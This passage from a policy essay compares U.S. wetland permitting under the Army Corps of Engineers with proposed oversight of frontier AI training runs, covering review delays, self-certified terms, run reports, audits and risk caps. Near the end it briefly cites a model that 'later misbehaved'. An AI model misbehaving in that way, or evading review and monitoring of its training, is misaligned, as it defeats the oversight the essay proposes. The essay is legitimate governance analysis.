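If officials sort well, the combined design catches as many dangerous runs as notification with audits, while making only a twentieth as many runs wait. It beats plain notification only if the waiting group contains at least about 64% of the danger. No single trigger is likely to sort that well, but a list of several would do better. The list could include a run much larger than any the developer has done, a new training method, or a current model that already has a dangerous ability.

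The riskiest training runs could be made to wait for a decision even after the review deadline passes. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers already does this with projects that might affect an endangered species, which cannot rely on the Corps's 45-day clock. In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote that if a missed deadline counts as permission, the regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest". She suggested a time-limited extension instead. A slow office would then delay the developer rather than expose the public to an unreviewed run, and 25 reviews a year is few enough for a small office to finish.

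Waiting isn't enough by itself, as the valley fills approved under permit 21 showed. An AI rule would also need stated grounds for refusal, such as poor security for the weights or a test network connected to the internet. *Certified Safe* would require the developer to submit a training timeline, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of its security measures. It would also require monitoring during the run. Testing the half-trained model would help with the hardest input, q, since officials would no longer depend on a forecast. If a second look caught 40% of the dangers that the first one missed, q would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

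**Self-certified terms for the rest.** In the Galveston files, individual review did little to make builders keep their promises, and builders who bought credits from a bank left better records than the others. This favours terms that produce a checkable record, such as a log showing that the test network was isolated or a list of who could copy the weights, over terms like "test the model adequately", which produce none.

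The records on permit 26 seem to have missed around two-fifths of the affected acreage because builders did not have to report small fills. A rule for AI training could avoid this gap by requiring a report for every run. Developers could list their small experiments in one monthly filing instead of submitting hundreds of separate forms. Officials would read few of these reports when they arrived, but they could use them to choose which runs to audit and to investigate accidents.

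Because AI models become outdated so quickly, the self-certified terms might last only six months or a year. An agency may need a hearing or a round of public comment to revoke a general permit, but it can let one expire by doing nothing, a legal advantage that Biber and Ruhl mention only in a footnote. The wetland record also shows the limits of expiry. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *US Army Corps of Engineers announces publication of 2026 nationwide permits* (2026) describes the permits as having "no major changes from 2021". An AI regulator would find it harder to renew old terms out of habit if it had to publish what it had learned from the latest reports and incidents.

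The Corps had the power to withdraw permit 21 for many years before it suspended the permit in Appalachia. The American government acted much faster against AI models in June 2026, but without published criteria. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a White House meeting in August, meant to end the confusion, produced a new voluntary framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still could not tell in October which models the framework covered. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a legal power to block dangerous deployments, along with safeguards against its misuse. A power over training, which Anthropic's summary does not propose, would need the same safeguards.

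Permit 12 let a pipeline company apply the half-acre limit separately at each of more than 2,000 crossings, but the Corps has been stricter about builders who use several permits on one project. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Timely Reissues Nationwide Permits*, the 2026 conditions make clear that a builder cannot add the permits' acreage limits together. An AI regulator could likewise add up the computation behind merged models, as the European Commission does, and compare each new model with the last one officials reviewed instead of the last one trained. Otherwise a developer could split a large advance into ten small steps and never have to wait for review.

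A total also needs a limit, as the pipeline cases showed. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the risk of catastrophe that each company may run, for instance at 1% a month as estimated by outside assessors. It gets that figure by spreading a total risk of about 40% over three companies and 18 months. The example shows why the total should be counted, since a monthly limit that sounds strict can add up to a very large risk. The group admits that the estimates would be subjective and that companies would press the assessors to lower them.

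The Galveston district's database listed far more inspections than its files could support, so someone outside the office that keeps the records has to check. Most existing checks on AI are too narrow, because external assurance largely leaves out the risks of using a model inside the company before release, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors on the grounds that one improvement at a frontier developer benefits everyone who builds on its models.

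Khan raises the usual objection that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Rotating auditors, or letting somebody else choose them, would help. She also questions whether the government should build a private auditing industry when there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for officials to assess directly. Direct assessment seems right for now, although the government would have to find the staff.

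### What would count against each feature

| Feature | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the riskiest runs | Reviewers change almost nothing, developers don't alter their plans beforehand, and dangerous models still come from approved runs |
| Self-certified terms for the rest | Spot checks find that developers often break terms they certified, or this group produces most of the dangerous models |
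| A report for every run | After several years, the reports have not helped officials choose an audit or trace an incident |
| Short expiry | The regulator renews the same terms each time while the models change |
| Power to withdraw | Officials use it mainly against companies that are out of favour, or never use it after serious incidents |
| A running total | Models built in many small steps prove no more dangerous than officials would have judged from the last step alone |
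| Independent checks | Auditors pass companies whose serious failures come to light in other ways |

Most of this evidence would take years to collect, but a regulator could start measuring q before any law took effect. It could reconstruct notices for past training runs, using only what the developers knew beforehand. Some would be for models that later misbehaved, such as Claude Mythos 5, and others for models that did not. Reviewers who had not followed the news would then say which runs they would have held back. If they did no better than chance, making developers wait would delay safe runs for nothing, and the money would be better spent on audits and testing models during training.
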